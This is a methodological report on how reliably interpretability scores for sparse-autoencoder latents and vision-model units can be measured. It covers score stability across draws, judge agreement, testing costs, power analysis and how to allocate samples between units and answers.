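Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation and detection scores, so the scorer was mostly responding to the explanation's meaning. Choosing different snippets made a very large difference. One Pythia latent received nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws of snippets. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanation barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability to the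 text used for scoring.

The lists of best latents were similarly unstable. For simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random lists would. With 239 Pythia latents, that means they usually had one latent in common or none. Purity and detection did little better, at one to about two times the overlap expected by chance. Fuzzing was the exception, with an overlap of five to six times chance, though this is still only about two latents out of ten. When only the wording changed, nine of the ten best Pythia latents on detection stayed the same. (The numbers of shared latents are calculated from the published ratios.)

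A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret. A latent that responds to legal phrases may really be clear on one corpus and obscure on another, which would be a property of the latent rather than noise. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, where specialised latents are a less convincing explanation because both corpora are general text.

### Steady averages and a shared shift

Averages over latents were often much steadier than the scores of individual latents. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora and between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. We would expect this if the errors of different latents were independent, because they would then largely cancel in the average. A stable average is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are reliable.

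However, the mean simulation score varied widely across draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. Independent random choices of snippets would have changed averages over 159 or more latents by only a few hundredths. The five draws also ranked in the same order in both models. Something must have affected all the latents in a draw together, possibly a shared random seed or shared evaluation text, though the paper does not discuss this.

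The version of the ICC that the team used for draws counts such a shift as noise, which helps explain why some of the values are negative. Without the shift, the ICC for simulation would be about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, according to this report's estimate from the published means and standard deviations. Individual scores would still be unreliable. The shift also matters because testing more latents averages out independent errors but not an error that all the latents share.

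### What a low ICC can mean

An ICC can be low because the measurements are noisy or because the units hardly differ. Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the ICC is 0.90. If their standard deviation is 0.02, the ICC is 0.14, although the measurement is equally precise.

This matters for detection because its scores barely differed between latents, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in each draw. Each score is based on yes-or-no judgments of ten activating and ten non-activating snippets, so it can change only in steps of 0.05, and many latents must have had identical scores. A list of the ten best therefore depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

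The small spread is only part of the explanation. When the team changed the explainer instead of the snippets, detection scores were just as close together, but the ICC was 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus. Both explanations were tested on the same text, so if that text happened to suit a latent, the latent did well with both explainers, and this luck was included in the ICC as if it were a lasting property of the latent. A reliability figure therefore covers only the things that changed between the runs, and high reliability across explainers or paraphrases does not guarantee high reliability across examples.

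Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs and estimated that the design accounted for 0 to 15% of the variation, depending on the score and the model, and the four pipeline choices for the rest. The pipeline can therefore easily confound comparisons of SAE designs. These shares add up to about 100% without including one for differences between latents, so they don't measure how much latents differ from one another.

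The team proposes running a Stability Check before interpreting such scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times while varying one factor, preferably the draw of examples, because redrawing them takes few resources and often causes the most instability. They calculate the ICC, which should be at least 0.50, and the overlap of the top lists, which should be at least twice what chance would produce. The team considers passing both a minimum condition, not evidence that the scores measure interpretability. Also reporting each run's mean and standard deviation would show whether a low ICC comes from a shared shift or from latents that hardly differ.

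Scores that fail the check can still be useful after averaging. Detection had an ICC of 0.18 for one draw on Pythia, so the average of five draws would have a reliability of about 0.52 if their errors are independent. Simulation had an ICC near zero, so five draws would be far too few.

The study used only one scorer, two explainers and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 latents in each condition. The same model reworded the explanations and scored them, which may have made paraphrasing look more harmless than it is. The authors point out most of these limits and do not claim that their results apply to other scorers, layers or SAE designs.

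### When judges agree

Other studies report much better agreement, though mostly between judges rather than between draws of examples. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder detection experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the 56 latents had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. The published spread suggests a true standard deviation of about 0.22. With that spread and so few human answers per latent, even perfect agreement would have produced a correlation just under 0.9, so Claude was about as close to the human as the data could show.

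Two human judges, both authors, had a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents. This is surprisingly high for only three to five prompts per latent. With the same assumed spread, scores from two independent sets of four prompts would be expected to correlate at about 0.5, even if the judges were equally good. Perhaps both judges saw the same prompts, so that a prompt that was difficult for one was probably difficult for the other. The correlation would then be evidence that they read the prompts alike, but not that new prompts would give the latents similar scores. Claude's correlations with the two judges were 0.86 and 0.69, which suggests that results from so few prompts vary considerably. People who know the field less well might also agree less.

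More recent models agree well with each other too. *C²R* (2026), a study of a new way to train SAEs, scored 128 latents per SAE with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The correlation between the two judges' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. In a user study, GPT-5-mini matched people's judgments 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. If most of the judgments are easy, the match rate can be high even when GPT-5-mini and people often disagree about the few difficult cases.

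These results are consistent with the low ICCs, because two judges can agree almost perfectly about the same examples and the score can still change when the examples do. The intruder detection experiment also had three advantages over the stability study. It needed no explanations, Claude judged at least 50 prompts per latent, and the latents' scores were widely spread, which makes them much easier to rank reliably than detection scores that nearly all lie within 0.1 of each other. Nobody has yet run intruder detection several times on fresh examples and reported the ICC, which would be the most direct comparison.

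### Another test, another order

Even a perfectly reliable score describes only how a unit does on one particular test. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme 2-AFC queries, down to the 85th percentile of a unit's activations, scores fell for almost every unit. With synthetic references, scores were already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They therefore gave no sign that milder images activate a unit for a different reason, which would make the task unfair.

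The order of the units also changed, and a unit's score on the easy task poorly predicted how far it would fall. The fall in the average is far too large to be noise, but some of the reordering is noise. With a reliability of 0.79, two rounds of the *same* task would have a correlation of about 0.79, and units that scored high by chance in the easy round would tend to fall more in the next. The paper does not separate this noise from real changes in the order, so the size of those changes is unclear.

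Latents can also do very well on one test and fail another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new passages that should activate a latent, and checked whether they did. Eight latents had automated interpretability scores above 0.9, but none of the new passages activated them. For three of the eight, the passages may be at fault, because they began immediately with the text that was supposed to activate the latent. Other latents responded reliably to new passages but had interpretability scores of 0.6 or less, and most of these looked interpretable when the researchers examined them.

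### An error that more units cannot remove

The 2-AFC task has a weakness that affects some models more than others. A participant can sometimes find the right answer from the weakly activating references alone, without knowing what the unit responds to. For instance, if all of those references show corn and one of the queries does too, the other query must be the right answer.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens for two models from the nine-model experiment, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. It replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still did better than guessing, choosing correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).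 Borowski and colleagues' control without references had not revealed this because it also removed the weakly activating images.

In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's own baseline, which left 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 and so reversed their order. Another way to correct for the baseline, which is not in the paper, is to divide each model's gain by the points available above its baseline. ResNet-50 had 40 points available and ViT-B/32 had 46.4, so their gains were 57.5% and 56.9% of what was available, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is therefore good evidence that the published order is unreliable, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

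Whether the baseline should count as an error is also debatable. The task measures how well people can predict which image activates a unit more, and knowing what the unit does not respond to is a legitimate way to do that. Zimmermann and colleagues list it as one of two strategies for solving the task. But most readers would take the score as a measure of how well people understand what makes the unit activate, and under that reading the baseline is an error.

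Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with other tasks. In one, people click on the part of a new image where they expect the unit to be active, and a heatmap determines whether they are right. People can't choose by elimination in this task, but their scores depend on the method that produces the heatmap. When the team rescored the same clicks with a second method, the median scores of all six models fell by 0.06 to 0.14, and SigLIP went from slightly ahead of DINOv2 to 0.07 behind it.

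Testing more units would not solve problems like these. The error in a model's average comes partly from testing only some of its units and partly from the task, and a larger sample reduces only the first part. With 84 units and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the mean is about 0.016. Testing every unit would reduce it to zero, but people would still be able to answer 60% of ResNet-50's trials correctly without useful positive examples. More units would only make ResNet-50's three-point lead look more certain, even though the two baselines differ by more than six points.

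Elimination is probably easier for some units than for others, depending on how much their weakly activating images have in common. A unit whose weakly activating images all show corn would have this advantage in every round of testing. The variance calculation would count the advantage as between-unit variance, because it removes only what changes from one answer to the next. The standard deviation of 0.133 in the illustration therefore estimates how much units differ *on this task*, and an unknown part of it may have nothing to do with how well people understand what activates them. Researchers could estimate that part by running the control condition on the same units and comparing the two scores for each unit, but Colin and colleagues report their control results only as one average per model.

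## Why not test every unit?

Having people judge every unit would remove the sampling error from a network's average, but Zimmermann and colleagues ruled this out for their nine-model experiment because it would cost too much. Testing GoogLeNet alone, with 30 answers for each of its roughly 7,000 units, would take more than 200,000 answers, at an estimated cost of around $25,000.

The published details roughly account for this price, although the paper does not include the calculation. Each worker received $2.79 for a session with 40 real trials, or about 7 cents per answer, so 210,000 answers would cost about $14,600. But only 76,000 of the 133,310 answers that the team collected in the nine-model experiment passed the quality checks. At that pass rate, 210,000 usable answers for GoogLeNet would cost about $25,700 if the researchers also paid for the answers they discarded.

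This sum is feasible. It is about twice what the team spent on the entire nine-model experiment, which Zimmermann and colleagues put at $12,000 or more in their later paper on the MIS. The stronger objection to testing every unit is that the same money would pay for a comparison of many networks.

The later paper estimates that human testing of all 70 million units in the MIS census's 835 models would cost more than a billion dollars. This is consistent with the nine-model experiment, which cost about $16 per unit. That experiment collected an average of about 99 usable answers for each of its 767 units, because the team tested many of them with two kinds of reference image and some at several levels of difficulty. At the GoogLeNet rate of $3.57 per unit, testing the whole census would cost about $250 million.

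Recruiting enough workers would be even harder. The team let each worker take part only once, to avoid learning effects, and accepted only experienced workers from six countries. Testing the 835 models under the same rules would take more than 52 million workers whose answers passed the checks.

Human answers have not become cheaper since then. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 participants $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 for 15,000 answers, about 9 cents each. They covered nearly 6,000 of the 42,240 latents in their six SAEs because they collected only two or three answers per latent instead of 30. Two or three answers per latent are enough to estimate a model's average, but far too few to score an individual latent.

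### What automated testing costs

The MIS census shows that automated scoring of whole vision models is feasible. Before the 2-AFC task existed, a 2017 method called Network Dissection had already scored every convolutional unit in four networks, according to Colin and colleagues. It compared the places where a unit activates with hand-labelled outlines of known concepts, so it could only identify the labelled concepts.

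Testing every unit is therefore now infeasible only when people do the judging. But researchers still need human answers to check whether an automated score is accurate, and the evidence for the MIS comes from fewer than 1,000 units that people have judged.

For language models, the cost depends mainly on the scoring method. Paulo and colleagues estimated that explaining a million latents would cost $200, although the text snippets alone would cost about $440 at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. Either amount is much less than the cost of scoring the explanations. At the price given earlier, fuzzing the same million latents would cost $6,760.

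Some automated methods cost nearly as much as human evaluation. The cheaper form of simulation predicts a latent's activations on all the tokens at once, but it requires the probabilities the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal these, so researchers using such a model have to get a separate prediction for each token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that this would cost $219,100 for 100,000 latents with Claude Sonnet 3.5, or $2.19 each.

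At the other extreme, Paulo and colleagues estimated that embedding scoring would cost $50 for 100,000 latents. This method uses a small model to turn the explanation and the snippets into vectors, then checks whether the explanation is closer to the snippets that activate the latent than to those that don't. But its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing. They suggest using it for quick, rough sorting.

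Cheaper methods let researchers afford to interpret more units. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Actual costs per latent have been higher than the lowest estimates. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied Paulo and colleagues' pipeline to 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B for about $50, including $45 for scoring. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a measured cost of $28.76 for 141 latents from a model that predicts protein structures. At that rate, testing all 2,048 latents in the SAE would cost about $420. This study used intruder detection and sent each trial as a separate request, so the cost depended on the number of trials. It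 would have been twice as high without a discount for batch processing.

The table puts these figures on a common scale. The conversions are not in the papers.

| Test | Basis | Per unit | Per million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC with people, 30 answers | estimate | $3.57 | $3.6 million |
| Token-by-token simulation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | estimate | $2.19 | $2.2 million |
| Intruder detection, Boltz-1 | actual cost | $0.20 | $204,000 |
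| Explanation and scoring, Llama 3.2 1B | actual cost | $0.09 | $93,000 |
| Explanation and fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70b | estimate | $0.007 | $7,000 |

The rows differ in the number of trials and the quality of the judge as well as in the method, so a cheaper row is not necessarily better value. Scoring every latent in an SAE with a few thousand latents is now cheap with any of the automated methods except token-by-token simulation. With millions of latents, the cost may be closer to the price of a laptop or of a house, depending on the method.

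### Catalogues of whole networks

Researchers catalogued units before they could score them automatically. Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability partly to the Circuits research programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues developed in 2020. As part of that programme, Olah's team hand-sorted the roughly 1,000 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) into families such as colour detectors and curve detectors. The team labelled the neurons but did not score how well other people could predict their behaviour.

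Automation made larger catalogues possible, beginning with OpenAI's explanations and scores for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated these with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task, and the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, now holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata.

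However, researchers who explain every unit may still score only some of them. Paulo and colleagues released explanations for entire SAEs, including some with 262,000 latents, but used just over 500 latents to compare ways of writing explanations. This makes sense because, by their estimates, scoring a latent by fuzzing costs more than 30 times as much as explaining it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also used randomly sampled latents to assess the interpretability of their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million latents.

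Public collections have since grown well beyond that. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five language models in the Gemma 3 family. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the collection the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The paper gives the sizes of the individual SAEs, so we can estimate the total. Together, the five models have 188 layers, and each layer has SAEs at three places and in two sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, which makes about 157 million latents. Each SAE also comes in two levels of sparsity and in a second version for the instruction-tuned model, which brings the total to over 600 million, though many of these latents probably overlap.

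Explaining and fuzzing the 157 million latents once would cost about $1.1 million at Paulo and colleagues' estimated rate. Intruder detection at the Boltz-1 rate would cost about $32 million. A large company could pay either amount, but no published study appears to have scored every latent in a collection this large.

### A census still samples the inputs

Even when every unit is tested, a unit's score depends on the inputs used to test it. The MIS uses only 400 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs for each unit, and another set could give the same unit a different score.

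Tests for language models often use far fewer inputs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. A language model writes an explanation of a latent from 15 passages of 21 tokens each, then predicts which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Two of the 14 come from the latent's strongest activations, two from its weaker ones, and ten from random places in the text. The score is the share of correct predictions.

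With 14 passages, the score can change only in steps of about 0.07. The ten random passages will rarely activate a sparse latent, so a judge who always answered "none" would usually score 10 out of 14, or 0.71, which is only four steps below a perfect score. For a latent with a true accuracy of 0.85, the standard error would be about 0.10 if the predictions were independent. Testing every unit this way would therefore produce many imprecise scores.

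The choice of text also determines which latents can get a score. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama, a large public text collection, through Gemma 2 9b and recorded which latents of a 131,000-latent SAE were active. On average across layers, 15% never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. The share that never activated fell to 5% with longer passages, and to 1% with short passages of text closer to the SAE's training data. So a census might leave nearly 20,000 latents in a layer without a score, or score almost all of them, depending on the text it uses.

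Most of an SAE's latents can go unscored because they stay inactive on the sample of text used to test them. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, about 2% of latents in the smallest stayed inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Testing every latent in the largest SAE on that sample would leave about 22 million of its 34 million latents without a score.

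### The list of units can change

The channels of a trained vision model are fixed, so everyone who tests GoogLeNet can test the same ones. But the latents of a language model's layer come from an SAE that researchers train afterwards, and retraining it from a different random starting point, called a seed, gives different latents.

Colin and colleagues measured how different the lists are. For each of their six vision models, they trained a second SAE with another seed. They counted an original latent as stable if the cosine similarity between its direction and the closest one in the second SAE was above 0.5. The share of stable latents ranged from 50.1% for CLIP to 83.7% for DINOv2.

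Even these figures may be too high. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is much closer than two random directions would normally be in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, but two latents that far apart can still respond to noticeably different things. Barez and colleagues report that in language models, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same across seeds. They find that frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. They recommend reporting stability whenever researchers evaluate an SAE.

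Averages seem to be much less sensitive to the seed than the lists are. When Colin and colleagues recalculated each model's median score on their clicking task using only the stable latents, it changed by at most 0.033. Only CLIP and DINOv3, which had been 0.001 apart, swapped places in the ranking. But some gaps between models changed considerably. CLIP's median fell from 0.797 to 0.764 and SigLIP's rose from 0.714 to 0.743, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.083 to 0.021.

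These results also suggest that not all unstable latents are bad. If they were, removing them would have raised the median of every model, but it rose in two and fell in four. The Boltz-1 study suggests the same. Judging only the latents that reappeared in independently trained SAEs would cut the cost of a full census from $420 to $43, not counting the extra training. In the test on 141 latents, this filter reduced the cost per discovery from $1.69 to $0.33. But the published costs imply that it would have kept only about 9 of the 17 discoveries, so nearly half of the useful latents were unstable.

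Colin and colleagues removed unstable latents from the original SAEs but did not ask people to judge the latents of the second SAEs, so their comparison is only indirect evidence that a new SAE would get a similar average. Even a census of one SAE's latents is a sample of one from the SAEs that training could have produced. To generalise to the layer, researchers would have to score several SAEs trained with different seeds and see how much the averages vary. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its SAEs, so they could do this for a language model without training any themselves.

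## How many units are needed, and how many trials on each?

Zimmermann and colleagues used a power analysis to choose the size of their nine-model experiment before running it. A power analysis calculates the smallest sample that would probably detect a difference of a given size. They chose 84 units per model and 30 answers per unit.

### Where 84 and 30 come from

The analysis started from the pilot study, in which the same people judged units from GoogLeNet and from a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier). The two networks' average scores differed by 0.10, and the standard deviation of the scores was 0.15. Dividing the first number by the second gives an effect size, called Cohen's *d*, of 0.67. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

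The team then chose two probabilities. The significance level, which they set at 0.01, is the chance of declaring a difference between two models that are in fact equally interpretable. The power, which they set at 0.95, is the chance of detecting a difference of the planned size if it exists. (The appendix calls this the β-level, a term that normally means the chance of missing the difference.)

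They planned to use the Mann-Whitney U test because the more common t-test assumes roughly normal scores, and proportions of correct answers between 0.5 and 1 are unlikely to be normal. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks the units of both models in one list and checks whether one model's units tend to rank higher. With these inputs, the software G*Power returned a minimum of 86 units per model.

A textbook formula for the number of units per model, *k*, gives nearly the same answer:

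*k* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*s*/δ)²

Here δ is the difference to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the significance level and the power. For the team's settings they are 2.58 and 1.64, which makes *k* 80. An adjustment for small samples raises *k* to 82. The Mann-Whitney test needs about 5% more units than a t-test when the scores are normal, which raises *k* to 86. This figure apparently assumes normal scores, although the test doesn't require them. With the least favourable distribution, the team would have needed 95.

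The other inputs also rest on assumptions. A difference of 0.10 is a sensible target because it is the smallest difference that the team would consider practically relevant. The pilot also found a difference of 0.10, but that alone would have been a poor reason to choose it, since other pairs of models might differ by less.

The standard deviation of 0.15 comes from a pilot with two models and a group of lab members, but the analysis applies it to crowd workers and to seven more models. The figure includes noise, so it also depends on how many answers the pilot collected per unit, which the appendix does not give.

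The significance level of 0.01 is the usual 0.05 divided by five. This is a Bonferroni correction, which allows five tests while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. But nine models form 36 pairs. For the published comparison, the team used another rank-based test, the Conover test, with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 36 p-values with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on. At the strictest of these levels, 84 units give roughly an 85% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, not 95%. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

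The team chose the number of answers using a separate limit of 0.1 on the noise in each unit's score. Noise is greatest for a unit that scores 0.50, which needs 25 answers to meet this limit, while a unit that scores 0.80 needs 16. Thirty answers therefore leave a margin, although having three people answer each set of images reduces it.

Finally, the answers had to divide evenly among the participants. Earlier work had given each person up to 24 trials. The team chose 40 real trials per person, because people might lose focus or start guessing in a task with 100 or more. With 86 units and 30 answers per unit, the total is 2,580 answers, which is not a multiple of 40. With 84 units, it is 2,520, enough for 63 participants with 40 trials each. Dropping two units lowers the power by only about half a percentage point.

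### How precise is an average over 84 units?

The standard error of an average over *k* units, drawn at random from a network with *N* units, is:

SE = (*s*/√*k*) × √(1 − *k*/*N*)

The second factor, the finite-population correction, lowers the standard error when the sample covers a large part of the network, because fewer units are left unmeasured. For 84 of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units, the correction is 0.994, so the standard error stays at 0.016 and the 95% interval is about ±0.03.

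The correction becomes important only when a study tests a large share of the units. When half are tested, it reduces the standard error by 29%. For small samples, the size of the network hardly matters. If the scores vary equally in both, 84 latents from an SAE with 34 million estimate its average score about as precisely as 84 channels estimate GoogLeNet's. The correction applies only to the error that comes from differences between units. A study that tested all 7,000 units with one answer each would still have a standard error of about 0.005 from the noise in the answers.

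A comparison of two models combines two such errors. With 84 units per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.023, and its 95% interval is ±0.045. The table shows how many units per model are needed under the formula for smaller differences, assuming a standard deviation of 0.15 and no finite-population correction.

| True difference | 5% significance, 80% power | 1% significance, 95% power |
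|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 140 | 320 |
| 0.03 | 390 | 890 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,500 | 8,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of units needed. Detecting a difference of 0.02 at the conventional levels therefore requires about ten times as many units as Zimmermann and colleagues used.

### What the nine-model experiment could and could not show

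The experiment found few significant differences between models, which is compatible with the later MIS census, where model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The experiment was built to detect a difference of 0.10, and only models from nearly opposite ends of the census range differ by that much. This comparison is rough because MIS and human scores are not on exactly the same scale. Even at the 5% level with no correction for multiple tests, 84 units give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.065 but only a 14% chance of detecting one of 0.02.

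A non-significant result doesn't mean that two models are equally interpretable. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1.5 to 7.5 percentage points. This excludes 10 points, so the team could fairly say that the models don't differ by an amount they consider relevant. But the interval includes many smaller differences as well as zero, and a larger study might find one.

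The experiment is more convincing on its main question, whether scale makes units more interpretable. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but none of the eight other models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. If scale alone made units much more interpretable, say by 0.10 or more, the experiment would very probably have shown it.

The study by Zimmermann and colleagues had much less power to detect a gradual trend across models, because the sample size for a trend is the number of models, not the number of units. With photographs as references, it found no relationship between a model's accuracy and its interpretability. The census later found a correlation of about −0.5 across hundreds of models. With only nine models, a correlation must be stronger than ±0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5 is about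 one in four. Testing every unit in those nine models would have raised that chance very little.

### Are 2,520 answers a sample of 2,520?

The power analysis treats the number of units and the number of answers per unit separately. To see how they trade off, suppose a study draws *k* units at random and collects *n* independent answers on each. As before, *b*² is the between-unit variance and *m* the mean score. Let *w*² be the average variance of a single answer around its unit's true score, which equals *m*(1−*m*) − *b*². A unit's measured score then has a variance of *b*² + *w*²/*n* around the network's average. Averaging over *k* units divides this by *k*:

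Variance of the model's average = *b*²/*k* + *w*²/(*kn*)

The *b*² term comes from testing only some of the units, and it shrinks only when the study tests more of them. The *w*² term comes from noise in the answers and depends only on their total number, *kn*. So for a fixed total, the average is most precise when the study spreads the answers over as many units as possible.

The table applies this to the earlier example, which has a mean of 0.80 and a between-unit standard deviation of 0.133. All three designs use 2,520 answers. The last column shows how many independent answers, each on a different unit, would give the same precision.

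| Units × answers per unit | Share of variance from the choice of units | Standard error | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 × 30 | 79% | 0.016 | 600 |
| 840 × 3 | 27% | 0.009 | 2,060 |
| 2,520 × 1 | 11% | 0.008 | 2,520 |

With 84 units, the 2,520 answers provide only about as much information as 600 independent answers, because answers about the same unit resemble one another. Once ten people have solved a trial about an easy unit, an eleventh correct answer provides almost no new information about the rest of the network. Even unlimited answers on the same 84 units would leave a standard error of 0.0145, the same as about 760 independent answers would give. The relevant sample size for a claim about the network is therefore the number of units.

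Ignoring this grouping makes results look too certain. Treating the 2,520 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.008, half the correct value. Comparing two equally interpretable models at the 5% level would then produce a "significant" difference about one time in three.

Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this mistake by bootstrapping the unit averages. They repeatedly drew new samples from the measured units and calculated their intervals from how much the mean varied.

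The control experiment by Colin and colleagues, which removed the useful positive references, used a binomial test that treats each answer as independent. If its trials covered 84 units per model, and those units differed as much as the ones in the illustration, the interval for ResNet-50 would widen from 58.1–62.0% to about 56.6–63.4%, still clearly above guessing. The interval for ViT-B/32 would widen from 51.3–55.9% to about 50.0–57.2%, so the evidence that people beat chance on that model would be borderline. The actual spread between units in this experiment is unknown, and a smaller spread would widen the intervals less.

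Answers from the same person can also resemble one another, because some people are better at the task. If the 63 participants' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.05, which is a guess, the standard error would rise from 0.016 to 0.0175 with 84 units and from 0.008 to 0.010 with 2,520. A study that spreads its answers over many units should also recruit many participants.

### When each new unit has a cost of its own

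So far the calculation assumes that an answer costs the same whether it concerns a new unit or one already in the sample. Suppose instead that adding a unit costs *c*ᵤ, apart from the answers, and that each answer costs *c*ₐ. For a fixed budget, the number of answers per unit that gives the most precise average is:

*n* = (*w*/*b*) × √(*c*ᵤ/*c*ₐ)

Collecting more answers per unit makes sense if adding a unit takes many resources, if answers are noisy, or if the units differ little. In the illustration, *w*/*b* is about 2.8, so the best number of answers per unit is about three if adding a unit takes the same resources as one answer, and nine if it takes the same resources as ten.

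When the references are photographs, adding a unit takes almost no extra computation. Researchers need to run the photographs through the network only once to rank them for all its units, and Zimmermann and colleagues call this computation negligible. The best design then collects one answer per unit.

Synthetic references are more expensive because a program has to generate them separately for every unit. The team made them for 100 units in each of seven models and estimated that the electricity cost about $300, or 43 cents per unit. At the GoogLeNet rate given earlier, a usable answer costs about 12 cents. With these costs, the best number under the formula is five answers per unit, and anything from three to ten is nearly as good. Thirty answers per unit would cost almost twice as much for the same precision. Thirty would be the best number only if each new unit cost about $13, as much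 as 112 answers.

With language models, the fixed work for each new latent is mainly writing its explanation, which is small compared with the work of scoring it, so adding latents takes little extra work here too. Each new latent also brings its own draw of example texts. Testing one explanation on more snippets makes its score more precise, but doesn't show whether another draw would have produced a better explanation.

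However, sampling more latents does not remove a shift that affects a whole draw. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the number of independent draws and acknowledge a single draw as a limitation.

One answer per unit is enough to calculate a study's average and standard error, but not to separate the variation between units from noise. That takes two or three answers per unit, on different images. In the illustration, going from one answer per unit to three raises the standard error only from 0.0080 to 0.0088.

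### When many trials per unit are right

A study needs many trials per unit when its conclusions are about particular units. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two units with true scores of 0.85 and 0.75 at the 5% significance level, it needs about 250 answers on each. A study also needs precise scores for individual units if it publishes a ranking, picks units for closer inspection or tests whether an automated score agrees with people.

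*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, classified individual latents as interpretable or not. The researchers ran 24 to 54 intruder detection trials on each of the 141 latents (median 42) and counted a latent as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time. A judge who only guessed would be right 20% of the time, and even with 24 trials would reach this bar less than once in a thousand attempts, so almost no latents should be counted as interpretable because of lucky guesses.

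Latents near the bar are harder to classify. With 42 trials, the score of a latent whose true accuracy is 0.50 has a standard error of 0.08, so it has a roughly even chance of passing. The number of latents that pass also depends heavily on the bar. The released code includes a looser criterion, which requires only that the judge beat guessing at the 5% level. Of the 141 latents, 61 meet it, compared with 17 discoveries under the stricter bar. If none of the latents were interpretable, about seven would be expected to pass the looser test by chance.

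More answers per unit also help when a study tests the same units under two conditions, such as with photographs and with synthetic references. If changing the condition shifted every unit's true score by the same amount, the differences between units would cancel out, leaving only the noise in the answers. In the illustration, the standard error of the comparison with 84 units would be 0.011 instead of 0.023, and doubling the answers per unit would improve it as much as doubling the units. Real changes affect some units more than others, so the number of units still matters.

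Such a comparison requires the same units in each condition. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every difficulty level because of an oversight. They repeated the analysis with those 63 and reached the same conclusion. Two different models cannot be compared this way, because the units of one have no counterparts in the other.

### A pilot with 80 neurons

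Colin and colleagues used real data to compare testing more units with collecting more answers. They collected judgments on 80 neurons of DINOv2 and used the average score, 0.5555, as the reference. They then simulated smaller studies. For each design, they drew part of the data 200 times and recorded how much the average varied. Their "breadth" designs use fewer neurons, and their "depth" designs keep all 80 neurons but use fewer images and answers.

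The first two columns of the table contain the published results, and the other two contain estimates made for this report. The estimates assume that the full data had ten images per neuron and three answers per image, which fits the published spreads.

| Design | Average ± standard deviation | Answers used | Error for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 neurons, full data | 0.5555 | 2,400 | 0.011 |
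| Breadth: 10 neurons | 0.5586 ± 0.0291 | 300 | 0.031 |
| Breadth: 30 neurons | 0.5541 ± 0.0142 | 900 | 0.018 |
| Breadth: 60 neurons | 0.5552 ± 0.0057 | 1,800 | 0.013 |
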